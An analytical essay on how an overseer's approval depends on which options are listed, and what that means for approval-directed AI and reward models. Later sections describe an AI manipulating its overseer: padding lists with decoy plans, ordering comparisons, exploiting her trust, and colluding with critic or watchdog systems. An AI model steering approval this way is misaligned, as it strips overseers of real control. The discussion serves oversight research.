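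Such an experiment would need many engineers, because only those whose choices conflict can say whether they regret the conflict. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, just 35 of the 110 subjects both adopted the contraction rule and broke it, and Bayle and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 388 participants for a reliable test. A company that already logs its engineers' approvals could find many of the conflicts in its records and ask the engineers about them while they still remember their reasons.

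## Whether ratings or comparisons can give an AI a target free of the menu

If an overseer's approval of a plan depends on which other plans are listed with it, an AI could instead present one plan at a time and ask for a rating, or present two at a time and ask which is better. The AI can use either kind of answer to compute a target that stays the same when another plan is added to the menu. It is less clear that this target would still be what the overseer approves of.

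### Rating one plan at a time

Christiano's definition of approval relied on ratings, but he found them hard to give. In Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, he says that his evaluation of an action depends on what the system can do and on "what the alternative actions were". His advice to give the best action a 1 and the rest a 0 doesn't remove this dependence, because which action is best depends on which others are available. He also considers spreading the scores over the whole scale, but doubts that people can both notice small improvements and give the same action the same score every time. An evaluator with unlimited time could list the possible actions for itself, but no real overseer can.

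Let V(x, S) be the rating the overseer gives plan x when she can see the plans in S. If she rates each plan alone, the AI compares V(c, {c}), V(m, {m}) and V(a, {a}). Adding a plan to the menu changes none of these numbers, so the AI has a fixed target, and its choices will satisfy contraction consistency whatever ratings she gives. But she might have ranked the plans differently if she had seen them together.

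*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews many cases where people favour one option when they see both together and the other when they judge each alone. In one experiment, people imagined a dispute with a neighbour and judged possible settlements. One gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each side $500. When people saw both, 75 per cent found the unequal settlement more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71 per cent gave the equal one the higher rating.

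Slovic's gamblers ranked bets differently when pricing them than when choosing between them, but such reversals also occur when the question stays the same. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students what salary they would offer a programmer who had to work in an unfamiliar language called KY. Some students saw two candidates and others saw only one.

| | 70 KY programs, grade average 3.0 | 10 KY programs, grade average 4.9 |
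|---|---|---|
| Average offer when students saw both | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Average offer when students saw one | $26,800 | $32,700 |

The students knew what a grade average meant at their own university, which uses a five-point scale, but not whether 70 programs was a lot. Those who saw one candidate therefore relied on the grades, while those who saw both could tell that one had seven times the other's experience. An overseer who rates migration plans one at a time could have the same difficulty. If plan m leaves 0.3 per cent of the records for staff to repair by hand, she may not know whether that is good, and may base her rating on something easier to judge, such as how many departments move at once.

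Telling her what range to expect would help. In another of Hsee's experiments, one CD player held 5 discs and had little distortion, while the other held 20 discs and had more. Students who saw only one player offered $212 for the 5-disc player and $256 for the 20-disc player, but those who saw both offered more for the 5-disc player. The reversal disappeared when students learned the best and worst distortion figures on the market, because those who saw only one player then offered $222 for the 5-disc player and $177 for the 20-disc player.

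However, a range summarizes a menu. Hsee and colleagues had 294 students rate an applicant from 0 to 10 based on her score in an unfamiliar exam. Without knowing any other scores, students gave her 5.1 on average if she had scored 1,100 and 5.8 if she had scored 1,400. When they knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3. The ratings clearly distinguished a good applicant from a bad one only when students knew the range, and a different range would have produced different ratings.

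Designers could keep the target fixed by giving the overseer the same range every time, but the target could then conflict with her choices. Suppose the middle-choosing overseer rates every plan against a range that runs from c to a. She gives m the highest rating, so the AI carries out m even when a is unavailable and she would have chosen c. Earlier options also affect later ratings, because a person who rates options in sequence remembers the ones she has seen. Plan m may look timid after three reckless plans, even if it is shown alone.

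Hsee and colleagues think that people usually judge better when they see the alternatives, because this makes the trade-offs explicit. People who rate options separately can even rate a thing below a part of itself. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one of two dinnerware sets judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets judged the larger one more favourably.

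But comparison can exaggerate small differences. A shopper comparing two pairs of loudspeakers may buy the ugly pair because it sounds slightly better, even though at home she won't hear the difference and will see the speakers every day. Similarly, a company's staff will use only the database it chooses, so an overseer who rates each plan on its own may better predict how satisfied they will be. This is a poor reason to rate risks without comparing them, though, because losing records harms the company whether or not anyone knows that another plan would have lost fewer.

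### A model that scores options separately

Some AI systems have another model as their overseer, which can judge each option without remembering the last. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested Jev, a model that takes a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer. Jev classified short texts with known labels, such as messages from a bank's customers. The researchers recorded the odds between the right label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third label. Under IIA, the odds should not have changed.

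The odds between the two original labels changed with every kind of label the researchers added. After allowing for random variation between runs, adding one label typically multiplied or divided the odds by between 1.2 and 1.7. A label from an unrelated subject changed them by a factor of about 1.2, even though Jev gave that label a probability of at most 0.1 per cent. With 255 labels on the list, the factor was between 2.2 and 2.8. These figures come from the quarter of texts on which both original labels were serious contenders. Across all the bank messages, adding one label changed Jev's top answer only 5 or 6 per cent of the time, or 15 per cent if the label paraphrased the wrong answer.

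Rajput and colleagues then asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label. This almost removed the effect: adding labels changed the ratio between two labels' scores by at most about 2 per cent. But the label with the highest score was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than the label Jev picked from a list. With 128 labels, Jev found the right one 69 per cent of the time using separate questions and 85 per cent using the list. Seeing the alternatives apparently helped Jev tell similar labels apart, but it also made the odds unstable.

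Scoring options separately need not reduce accuracy when the list is short. The researchers also tested Kev-4B, a small model that always scores options independently. On the closely contested texts, Kev-4B was right 75 per cent of the time with two labels, compared with 73 per cent for Jev. With 255 labels, most of them irrelevant, Kev-4B fell to 58 per cent and Jev to 63 per cent.

We can't infer from these results how much worse an approval-directed AI would be with separate questions. A bank message has one correct label whatever else is on the list, so any effect of the list on Jev is an error. Sen's dinner guest has a reason to let the list matter, and its effect on his choice would not show up in answers to yes-or-no questions. Rajput and colleagues left preference tasks to future work. For classification, they advise using the list to pick an answer and separate questions to get scores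 that can be compared across lists. An AI's designers could similarly use separate questions to find out which plans are acceptable, then compare only those.

### Treating comparisons as a game

Christiano preferred comparisons. He had earlier suggested that a critic could answer each proposed action with a counterproposal, and he saw direct comparison as a simpler version of this. Let D(x, y) be a number that is positive if the overseer judges x better than y and negative if she judges it worse, with D(y, x) = −D(x, y). If her comparisons form a ranking, the AI should take the top-ranked action.

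If they form a cycle, no action is at the top. Arbital proposes treating the comparisons as a zero-sum game. Two players each name an action, and the player who names x against y wins D(x, y) from the other. The target is the minimax equilibrium, a lottery over actions that no action beats on average. If p(x) is the probability of x, this means that

the sum of p(x) × D(x, y) over all x is at least 0, for every action y.

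Suppose the overseer prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, all equally strongly. The equilibrium gives each action a probability of one third, as in rock, paper, scissors. If her preference for z over x becomes three times as strong, the probabilities become 20 per cent for x, 60 per cent for y and 20 per cent for z. Action y gains because it beats z, whose win over x is now the largest. An ordinary score V is the special case where D(x, y) = V(x) − V(y), and the lottery then picks only actions with the highest score.

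An AI can learn such a lottery by practising against itself. It draws two actions from its current policy, the overseer compares them, and training makes the winner more likely. Christiano argues that if this process converges, it converges to the equilibrium. He is content with that result because, for any action in the lottery, no alternative does better against every option.

Social choice theorists had already studied the same idea as a voting rule. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, define D(x, y) as the number of people who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. The equilibrium of the two-player zero-sum game with payoff D is called a maximal lottery. They trained a small language model to name a colour on behalf of three imaginary voters whose majority preferences formed a cycle. A method that approximates the maximal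 lottery produced each colour about a third of the time. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produced the same colour every time, and chance determined which colour it was.

These methods handle cycles well, but not menu dependence. Plan c wins all the middle-choosing overseer's pairwise comparisons, so the equilibrium gives it a probability of 1, though she picks m from the full menu. The method can even fail for an overseer with a cycle. If she would always pick x from {x, y, z}, the lottery still gives x a probability of only 1/3, because pairwise comparisons don't show what she picks from three options.

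Comparing plans in pairs therefore fixes the size of the menu at two but doesn't remove its influence. The game uses D(x, y) to choose among many actions, which assumes that the overseer would compare x and y the same way with the others in view. Designers could drop this assumption by showing her the full list each time and asking about two plans on it. For {c, m, a}, she would then favour m over both others, and the equilibrium would be m. But her answers would apply only to that list. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what it means for someone to prefer one response to another, and how well pairs of responses can reveal that preference.

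### Reward models and near-identical answers

Most reward models assume IIA. Like the robot in Freedman and colleagues' simulations, they assume that people pick an answer x with a probability proportional to exp(r(x)), where r(x) is its score. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can fail. If half of a group prefers dogs and half prefers cats, "dog" and "cat" get equal shares. Adding "feline" splits the cat lovers between "cat" and "feline", as in the similarity effect, while "dog" still gets half. No set of scores fits both lists, because scores that give "dog" and "cat" equal shares on the first list must also do so on the second.

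This can make a reward model favour an answer that most people like less than the alternatives. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer style B, 30 per cent prefer style A, and each list contains one A and three near-identical Bs. The people who prefer B choose among the three at random. So A gets 30 per cent of the choices and each B about 23 per cent, which makes A look like the most popular answer.

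To calculate the scores, let a share p of people prefer B and let each list contain n Bs. Call the scores r_A and r_B. Training adjusts them until the predicted share for A matches its real share, 1 − p:

exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + n × exp(r_B)) = 1 − p.

Rearranging gives the fitted odds of A to a single B:

exp(r_A) / exp(r_B) = n(1 − p) / p.

With three Bs, the odds are 3 × 0.3 / 0.7, or about 1.29, so A scores higher. With pairs, they are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, so B scores higher. With n Bs, A scores higher whenever n(1 − p) is greater than p, or equivalently when p is less than n / (n + 1), which is 75 per cent for three Bs.

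| Number of Bs beside one A | Odds of A to a single B when 70% prefer B | Support B needs in order to score higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | More than 50% |
| 2 | 0.86 | More than 67% |
| 3 | 1.29 | More than 75% |
| 9 | 3.86 | More than 90% |

The threshold is B's share of the places on the list. A style scores higher only if its share of the choices is larger than its share of the places.

Xu and colleagues produced this effect with real reward models. They asked whether the physicist Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, and was told to look for a concise answer 30 per cent of the time and an informative one 70 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of tests. A model trained on lists of one short answer and three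 informative ones did so in less than 50 per cent, and tended to score the short answers higher. The main results come from one question and simulated annotators, but the arithmetic behind the effect does not depend on either.

The effect is perverse when the language model being trained generates the lists. The more often the model writes in the popular style, the more places that style takes up, and the more support it needs to win. In one of their simulations, 60 per cent of people preferred a style that the model produced 80 per cent of the time. On lists of four that contain both styles, the popular one fills 66 per cent of the places on average, which is more than its 60 per cent support, so it loses. Long lists are common in products where a model suggests several replies and a human agent picks one to send.

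Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert each choice from a long list into several pairwise choices. The obvious way of doing this would not help in the example above, because each pick of A would count as a win over three Bs, while each pick of a B would count as only one win over A. In 100 lists, A would win 90 of these contests and B would win 70, which gives odds of 1.29 again. The developer would have to count A's three wins as one. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) develops a more general correction of this kind. It proves that the standard method of fitting rewards is not robust to near-duplicate answers, but that a version which gives those answers less weight is.

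Showing annotators only pairs does not remove the influence of other options either. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five people. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If the only options are red and blue, blue wins three votes to two. If annotators also compare each colour with green, red wins 7 comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2. A standard reward model then scores red highest, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. In their experiment, the model trained by RLHF switched from blue to red when green was added, while the maximal lottery still selected blue.

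Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe this as a failure of IIA, whereas Xu and colleagues complain that reward models assume IIA. Both are right, because they use the term for different conditions. Xu and colleagues mean Luce's condition on the odds between two options, which the reward model's formula always satisfies. Maura-Rivero and colleagues mean Kenneth Arrow's condition for group decisions, under which how the group ranks red and blue depends only on how its members rank those two. The fitted scores violate Arrow's condition because they also depend on how red and blue did against green.

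### Many steady people or one whose choices shift

No individual's preferences depend on the menu in the examples with styles, pets, colours and the two almost identical apartments. The odds between two options shift only because the reward model treats people who disagree as one chooser. Weighting near-duplicates or learning each group's preferences separately can fix this, but neither would help with a single overseer whose own choices change with the menu.

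Suppose we train a reward model on the middle-choosing overseer's choices, showing it each of the four menus of c, m and a equally often. She never picks a, so a's score falls as far as training allows. Her choice of c from {c, m} raises c relative to m, and her choice of m from {c, m, a} raises m by the same amount, so the two end up level. The reward model therefore predicts that she will pick c and m half the time each from both menus, when in fact she always picks c from the first and m from the second.

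Regularity, the rule that adding an option never raises another option's share, can help distinguish the two problems. Adding more Bs leaves A's share at 30 per cent and lowers the share of each B, which regularity allows. Adding a to {c, m} violates regularity because it raises m's share of the overseer's choices from zero to 100 per cent. A developer who found only the first pattern could explain the data without assuming that anyone's preferences depended on the menu.

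The distinction matters when choosing a better reward model. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) drops IIA by letting the values people put on options vary together, so that someone who likes one kind of tuna tends to like another. In a test on sushi preferences, a standard model chose two kinds of tuna for a menu of two. The correlated model replaced one of them with sea urchin, which tends to appeal to different people, and more diners then found a favourite on the menu. But a model like this still gives each person one set of values for all menus, so it must satisfy regularity and cannot describe an overseer who starts to favour m when a appears.

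As Sen argued for individuals, there may be good reasons for a group's verdict to depend on the menu. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) argues that both Arrow-style independence and menu independence force a social planner to ignore valuable context, and it weakens both. For example, an AI that serves several departments might be right to treat a plan differently once it learns what else each department could have had.

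### Changing the question

Developers can try to change people's answers to fit the reward model instead of changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people a scoring system for a delivery vehicle on a grid, then asked them to compare pairs of short paths. A common type of reward model assumes that people prefer the path that earns more points. Another assumes that they prefer the path whose moves are closer in value to the best moves available. The two assumptions can favor different paths. For example, someone who wins the lottery does better than someone who loses, but buying the ticket may have been a bad decision.

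The researchers asked three groups of nine people different questions. They asked the first group a neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", the second which path had "better immediate outcomes", to direct attention to the points, and the third which path reflected "better decision-making". The second wording moved answers slightly towards the model based on points, and the change was statistically significant. The third moved them slightly towards the model based on decisions, but that change could easily have been chance.

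A follow-up added tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, with ten people in each group. One new question was meant to make people consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up. Its only significant effect was an unintended shift in answers towards the model based on decisions. Training people to apply a rule worked better than rewording the question. However, people trained on one grid to apply the rule about decisions did not follow it noticeably more on another, perhaps because the calculations had tired them.

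Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change only how a person expresses her underlying values. This is plausible in their experiment, because the researchers had fixed the values in advance. Each path earned a definite number of points, and a person could correctly judge that one path scored more and that the other showed better driving, since the two questions measured different things.

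An overseer has no such scoring system for migration plans. She might have settled views both on how well things would go under m and on whether m is the right plan to pick from this list. If so, asking about outcomes would measure the first view without disturbing the second. But if she constructs her approval as she answers, the wording of the question helps create it. To find out which is happening, designers could ask her the neutral question, have her answer the question about outcomes for a week, and then ask the neutral one again. If her neutral answers had moved towards the model, the training would have changed her judgement as well as how she expresses it.

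If the designers trained the middle-choosing overseer to ignore the rest of the list, her answers might fit a single ranking that a reward model could learn easily. This would help if a decoy had been misleading her and she was glad to be rid of its influence, as many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects seemed to be, but not if she had been leaving the last free weekend for other departments, because the AI would no longer learn about a concern she still had. The designers couldn't tell these cases apart by the better fit, so they should ask her about the rule before training her to follow it.

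People may resist such training, because judging an action against the alternatives seems to come naturally. In the experiment with two grids, untrained people's answers fitted the model based on decisions better than trained people's answers fitted the model based on points, which agrees with Christiano's experience as an imaginary rater. The alternatives also go beyond the two paths on the screen, since a decision is good compared with everything else the vehicle could have done. An overseer can judge an AI's decisions this way only if she knows what else the AI could have done.

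## Which menu should count, and who draws it up

Even if the overseer's approval depends on the menu, designers can give an AI a definite target by specifying the menu. For example, the middle-choosing overseer picks m from {c, m, a}. But deciding which menu to specify is hard. If the AI has drawn up plans c, m and a, there are at least four candidate menus.

| Menu | What the overseer has to know | Could a real overseer do it? | What she picks |
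|---|---|---|---|
| The options on the list | What each listed plan involves | Yes | m |
| Every action the AI could take | Everything the AI can do, and the results | No | It depends how one counts actions |
| The options she would have listed herself | Enough about migrations to write a list | Yes, if someone asks her first | c, if she would have thought of c and m |
| Each plan against doing nothing | What happens if the records stay put | Yes, one plan at a time | Doing nothing |

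The list in front of her is the most practical menu, since both she and the AI know what is on it. But it may omit an option, because she can usually reject every plan and leave the records where they are, which is more cautious than c. If that counts as a plan, {c, m, a} is a list of four, and she picks c. Counting it every time removes the contradiction in her choices, because she then takes c from both {c, m} and {c, m, a}, and the ranking c, m, a fits all her answers. The contradiction returns when the AI adds plan e, which also switches off the old database, because m is then the middle of five and she picks it.

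A menu of every possible action would not depend on what anyone wrote down, but even Christiano's evaluator with unlimited time would have to decide what counts as one action. Suppose the company has twelve departments and a plan is any choice of departments to move. That gives 4,095 plans, and the middle one moves six departments, as m does. If moving the same departments in a different order counts as a different plan, there are about 1.3 billion plans, and the middle one moves eleven.

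In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano makes the judgement easier by requiring the overseer to know only what the AI knows. If an AI has to pick one of two boxes and a diamond is in one of them, she only needs to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given the AI's evidence. He expects training a real system to rely on fairly short periods of reflection, such as a week. In a 40-hour week, she could give each of the 4,095 plans about 35 seconds.

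If we applied the same standard to options, the menu would contain only the actions the AI had thought of. This shortens the menu, but it makes her approval depend on how thoroughly the AI searches. An AI that stops searching once it has found c and m should carry out c, but if it searches a little longer and finds a, it should carry out m.

The options she would have listed herself don't depend on the AI's search. However, an AI is most useful when it finds plans she would have missed, so the designers need a way to judge those too. They could approve a new plan if she would pick it once it was added to her own list. If her list is {c, m} and the AI finds plan b, which moves two departments, b passes because she would pick it as the middle option of the three. Plan a fails because she would still pick m from {c, m, a}. But c also passes because she would pick it from her original list, so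 the test doesn't determine whether to choose b or c.

The AI may also be wrong about what is on the overseer's menu. *Choice via AI* (2026) models an AI that recommends an option for each menu but may misinterpret the user's menu. The paper gives separate conditions for the AI to recommend only feasible options, to match the user's preferences, and to be consistent. An AI that took every menu to be {c, m, a} would always recommend m to the overseer who picks the middle option. If the menu was actually {c, m}, m would be available but she would not have picked it, and if it was {c, a}, m would not be available.

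Comparing each plan with doing nothing requires the least of her. But because doing nothing is the more cautious option in every pair, she always picks it, and the AI never moves a record. Her answers change with the default. If staff would otherwise carry out m by hand, she prefers only c to the default. If they would otherwise carry out a, she prefers both c and m. A less cautious overseer might prefer all three plans to doing nothing, and the AI would then have permission for any of them but no instruction about which to choose. The meaning of "doing nothing" can also change during the work, because stopping halfway through a migration leaves the company's records split between two databases.

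### The same plans in pairs and in threes

Naming the plans is not enough to fix her choice, because it also matters how she sees them. Suppose the AI shows her two of the three plans, keeps the winner, and then compares it with the third. There are three ways to do this:

- She picks c over m, then c over a.
- She picks c over a, then c over m.
- She picks m over a, then c over m.

She ends up with c whatever the order of the comparisons, although she picks m when she sees all three options together. A designer therefore couldn't find the problem by changing the order, as they could if her preferences were cyclic and the winner depended on the order.

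The condition she breaks is path independence, which the economist Charles Plott introduced in 1973. It requires that splitting a menu into parts, choosing from each part, and then choosing among the winners gives the same result as choosing from the whole menu:

C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)) for all menus S and T.

For an overseer who always names one plan, path independence is equivalent to contraction consistency. Suppose she satisfies path independence and picks x from a menu T. Let S be any smaller menu that contains x, and let a second menu hold the rest of T. Then x must be her choice from one of these two menus, and it isn't in the second, so it must be her choice from S. Conversely, contraction consistency gives her a ranking, and the top plan in a ranking wins however the AI groups the plans. So the format is guaranteed not to matter only if the overseer already has a fixed ranking.

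Longer lists give the AI more control. Suppose there are nine plans, numbered from most cautious to boldest. The middle-choosing overseer picks plan 5 from the full list and ends up with plan 1 if she sees them in pairs. The AI could instead show her three plans, then repeatedly show her latest choice with two new ones. If it saves plans 8 and 9 for last, her previous choice must be more cautious than both, so she picks 8. If it saves 1 and 2 for last, she picks 2. By choosing the order, the AI can get her to approve any plan except 1 and 9 without adding or hiding any plans. This assumes she treats each group as a new list and forgets the plans she has dropped, as a busy reviewer who sees three plans a day might well do.

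### When the AI writes the list

The AI can also change which plans are on the list. As we saw, adding two plans bolder than a moves her choice from m to a, and adding a single plan more cautious than c is enough to move it to c.

So when the AI writes the list, "do what the overseer would approve of" is circular, because what she would approve of depends on the list, and the list depends on what the AI does. The instruction doesn't specify which list to write, so the AI could carry out c, m or a and truthfully say that she had picked it from the plans available. We could require her to approve of the list as well, but she would have to compare it with other lists, and somebody would have to choose those.

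Letting the overseer make the final decision does not solve this. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that people who have the final say on whether to use an AI's work do not necessarily control the action the AI carries out. It also cites research on how systems can influence people's choices through the options they present. An AI can have this influence without intending to, because even an honest AI has to stop adding plans to the menu at some point.

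Training can make the influence deliberate, because developers who reward an AI for plans that its overseer approves also reward it for finding lists of options that lead her to approve them. Christiano accepts a more general version of this worry, writing that training would shape the actions shown to people so that "merely viewing them will distort the human's judgment", and that some safety researchers consider this a fatal flaw. A padded list is a mild example, since each plan on it may be described accurately.

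Padding is especially damaging when an overseer reads the list as information about what is possible. Suppose she starts out 50 per cent sure that the company can safely move half its records, and approves m only if she is at least 70 per cent sure. Engineers seriously propose a in 80 per cent of cases where m is safe and 20 per cent of cases where it isn't. If only engineers write the list, seeing a should make her 80 per cent sure that m is safe, so she approves it.

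Now suppose that when nobody has proposed a, the AI adds it with probability q, whether or not m is safe. If she sees a, the probability that m is safe is

(0.8 + 0.2q) / (1 + q).

This falls to 70 per cent when q is 0.2, and to 50 per cent when the AI always adds a. If q is above 0.2 and she knows it, she should stop treating a's presence on the list as a reason to approve m, even when the engineers did propose a. If she doesn't know, the AI can get her approval for m at any time by adding a to the list.

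The AI therefore can't treat her response to a as a fact it can discover and then act on. If she trusts its lists because it doesn't pad them, she will approve m when she sees a. Once the AI starts to exploit that response, her trust is misplaced, and she will stop responding that way if she finds out.

### Critics and counterproposals

One remedy is to have a second system add to or challenge what the first one proposes. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a pair of learning systems, A and B. In 99 per cent of cases, the AI takes the action that A proposes. In the rest, B can challenge the proposal. If it does, a human operator decides whether A's proposal was good and whether B was right to challenge it, each system gains or loses a point accordingly, and A has to propose a new action. B gets nothing for staying silent, so it should challenge only when it expects that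 the operator will probably agree. The operator can call on other AI systems for help, and B always gets a chance to challenge those systems too.

In this version B only objects, but in other versions the critic makes a counterproposal, and the overseer adjusts her rating of the original action based on how good the alternative is. A counterproposal could expose a poor list. For example, if the AI shows only m and a, the critic can point out that c is also available.

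The middle-choosing overseer's response to a counterproposal would depend on which plans she compares it with. If she compares it only with the original, the more cautious plan always wins. A critic can then replace m with c, c with a plan to move a single team, and that plan with doing nothing. If every plan stays on the list, the result depends on how many plans each side can add. After the AI has added two reckless plans to get plan a approved, the critic can bring her back to m by adding one or two plans more cautious than c. If the critic adds three, the overseer picks c.

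The critic would be more useful to an overseer who treats the list as information, because it could tell her that nobody had seriously proposed option a. Christiano distinguishes attempts to deceive the operator, which a good rebuttal might correct, from threats or attacks on her computer, which could secure her approval before she hears from the critic. A rebuttal also seems able to correct padding, if the critic knows why each plan is on the list and the overseer has some way to check what it says.

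However, the critic's reward also depends on her judgement, so it has an incentive to choose counterproposals for their effect on her. Christiano had recommended a related safeguard he called watchdogs, in which a slightly less intelligent filter would process the output of A and B before the operator saw it. He later dropped the idea because A and B might implicitly communicate with the filter, so its lower intelligence did little to reassure him. A critic that can communicate with the system it is meant to challenge may not be an independent source of options either.

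### Lists that somebody else writes

The designers could instead have the company's engineers write the list. The AI then couldn't pad it, and an overseer who reads the list as information could again learn something from seeing option a on it. But the engineers would have the influence the AI had before, and they might use it without noticing.

*Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (2026) gives an example from AI tutoring. A stuck student can usually see options such as asking for a hint, trying another step, asking a question or giving up, but asking a teacher, checking a textbook and taking a break are either unavailable or missing from the screen. This can happen without anyone wanting to keep students away from their teachers, because a list of the software's functions leaves out whatever the software doesn't do. Similarly, engineers who list ways to move the records may leave out hiring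 a contractor or keeping the old database.

The same paper recommends that researchers record which options are visible, whether the student can refuse or delay help, and which choices the defaults favour. A company could keep a similar record for its overseers, but it would show only how the menu was likely to influence them, not which menu would be neutral.

Excluding the AI from drawing up the list also wastes its ideas. It could send them to the engineers first, who would remove plans that nobody would carry out, but the AI would still decide which ideas to send. *Self++* (2026), a framework for AI in extended reality, allows the AI to shape the list as long as the user can recognise, contest and revise what it is doing. An overseer could then delete the reckless plans or ask for more cautious ones. This protects her if she knows that she tends to choose from the middle of a list, but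 otherwise she may see nothing to contest.

### Approving a rule for making lists

The overseer could also approve a general rule for making lists before she knows which plan it will favour. This is harder to exploit than a list written for one decision. But somebody has to offer her a set of rules to choose from. Suppose there are three:

1. List only plans that the company can undo within a day.
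2. List every plan that the engineers have tested.
3. List every plan that the engineers think could work.

Suppose an overseer who always picks the middle option is offered three rules for deciding which menu should count, ordered from cautious to bold. She picks the second. If somebody adds two bolder rules, she picks the third. She could first approve a rule for choosing which rules to consider, but she would have to pick that rule from a menu too, and so on without end.

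The regress does no harm if her approval stops depending on the menu at some level. She might insist that nobody list a plan they would not carry out, whatever other rules were on offer. Like her partial ranking of the plans, this rule would exclude some options without settling everything. The AI could no longer add reckless plans to get plan *a* approved, but it would still have to decide whether a list of serious plans should include two plans or three.

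She might instead judge menus by what she could get from them. A standard principle in economics ranks one menu at least as high as another if the first contains at least one of the best options from the two combined. Ryan (2014), in *Path independent choice and the ranking of opportunity sets*, extends this principle to people whose choices satisfy path independence but may not follow a preference ranking.

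The middle-choosing overseer violates path independence, and the principle misleads her. Suppose she has to choose between the lists {c, m} and {m, a}. From all three options together, she would pick m. Both lists contain m, so they are equally good by this principle. Yet she would pick c from {c, m} and m from {m, a}. To choose between the lists by their results, she would already have to know whether she wanted c or m.

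### What OpenAI tells its models

AI developers face some of these problems when they write rules for their models' behavior. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to follow the intent behind a user's instructions as well as the wording. When the intent is unclear, a model should make a safe guess and state its assumptions, or ask. Before a model takes on a longer task, it and the user should agree on which sub-goals it may pursue, what side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop for approval.

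In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London. The model describes a single set of arrangements, including non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks whether to go ahead. The user can correct the proposal but sees no alternatives. This is a sensible way to book a trip, but if an AI presented plan m in the same way, the middle-choosing overseer would be choosing between m and doing nothing, and she would reject m.

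Asking for approval more often might not help. OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything. An agreed scope reduces the number of decisions, but the user still has to approve the scope, and in the London example the model drafts it.

OpenAI also forbids its models to steer users to pursue an agenda of their own, including by concealing relevant facts or by selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints. When a user on a free plan wonders whether to upgrade, for example, the model should summarise both plans and acknowledge that the free one may be enough. An AI that added option a only to get its own favourite, m, approved would break this rule. But a model with no agenda still has to choose between showing {c, m} and {c, m, a}. Both lists could be honest, and the middle-choosing overseer would approve a different option from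 each.

None of these rules specifies which alternatives a model should consider when it predicts what a user would want. OpenAI updated the *Model Spec* in December 2025 and August 2026, but the summaries in its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to these rules. The *Model Spec* makes doing nothing the default only when two of its highest-level rules conflict. OpenAI also tells models to prefer actions that are easy to reverse. That would favour c, since moving one department back is easier than moving half the company, but it would favour c regardless of which plan the overseer would pick.

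OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model rarely knows a user's full situation. For example, it often can't tell whether she could hire a contractor or wait a month. OpenAI also argues that intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade off values, which is one reason it writes detailed rules instead of just telling models to be helpful and safe. The same argument applies to menus, because a more capable model could predict more accurately what the overseer would pick from any given menu, but those predictions wouldn't determine which menu to use.

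The overseer would have to supply that information. OpenAI suggests recording the agreed scope in fields such as permitted tools, latest finishing time and maximum cost, with a space for further details. For the migration, that space could list the plans to compare, who proposed each, and whether doing nothing counts as a plan. If it listed c, m and a and excluded doing nothing, the AI would have a definite target in m. The AI could also tell from the record when that approval had lapsed, for example because the engineers had withdrawn a.
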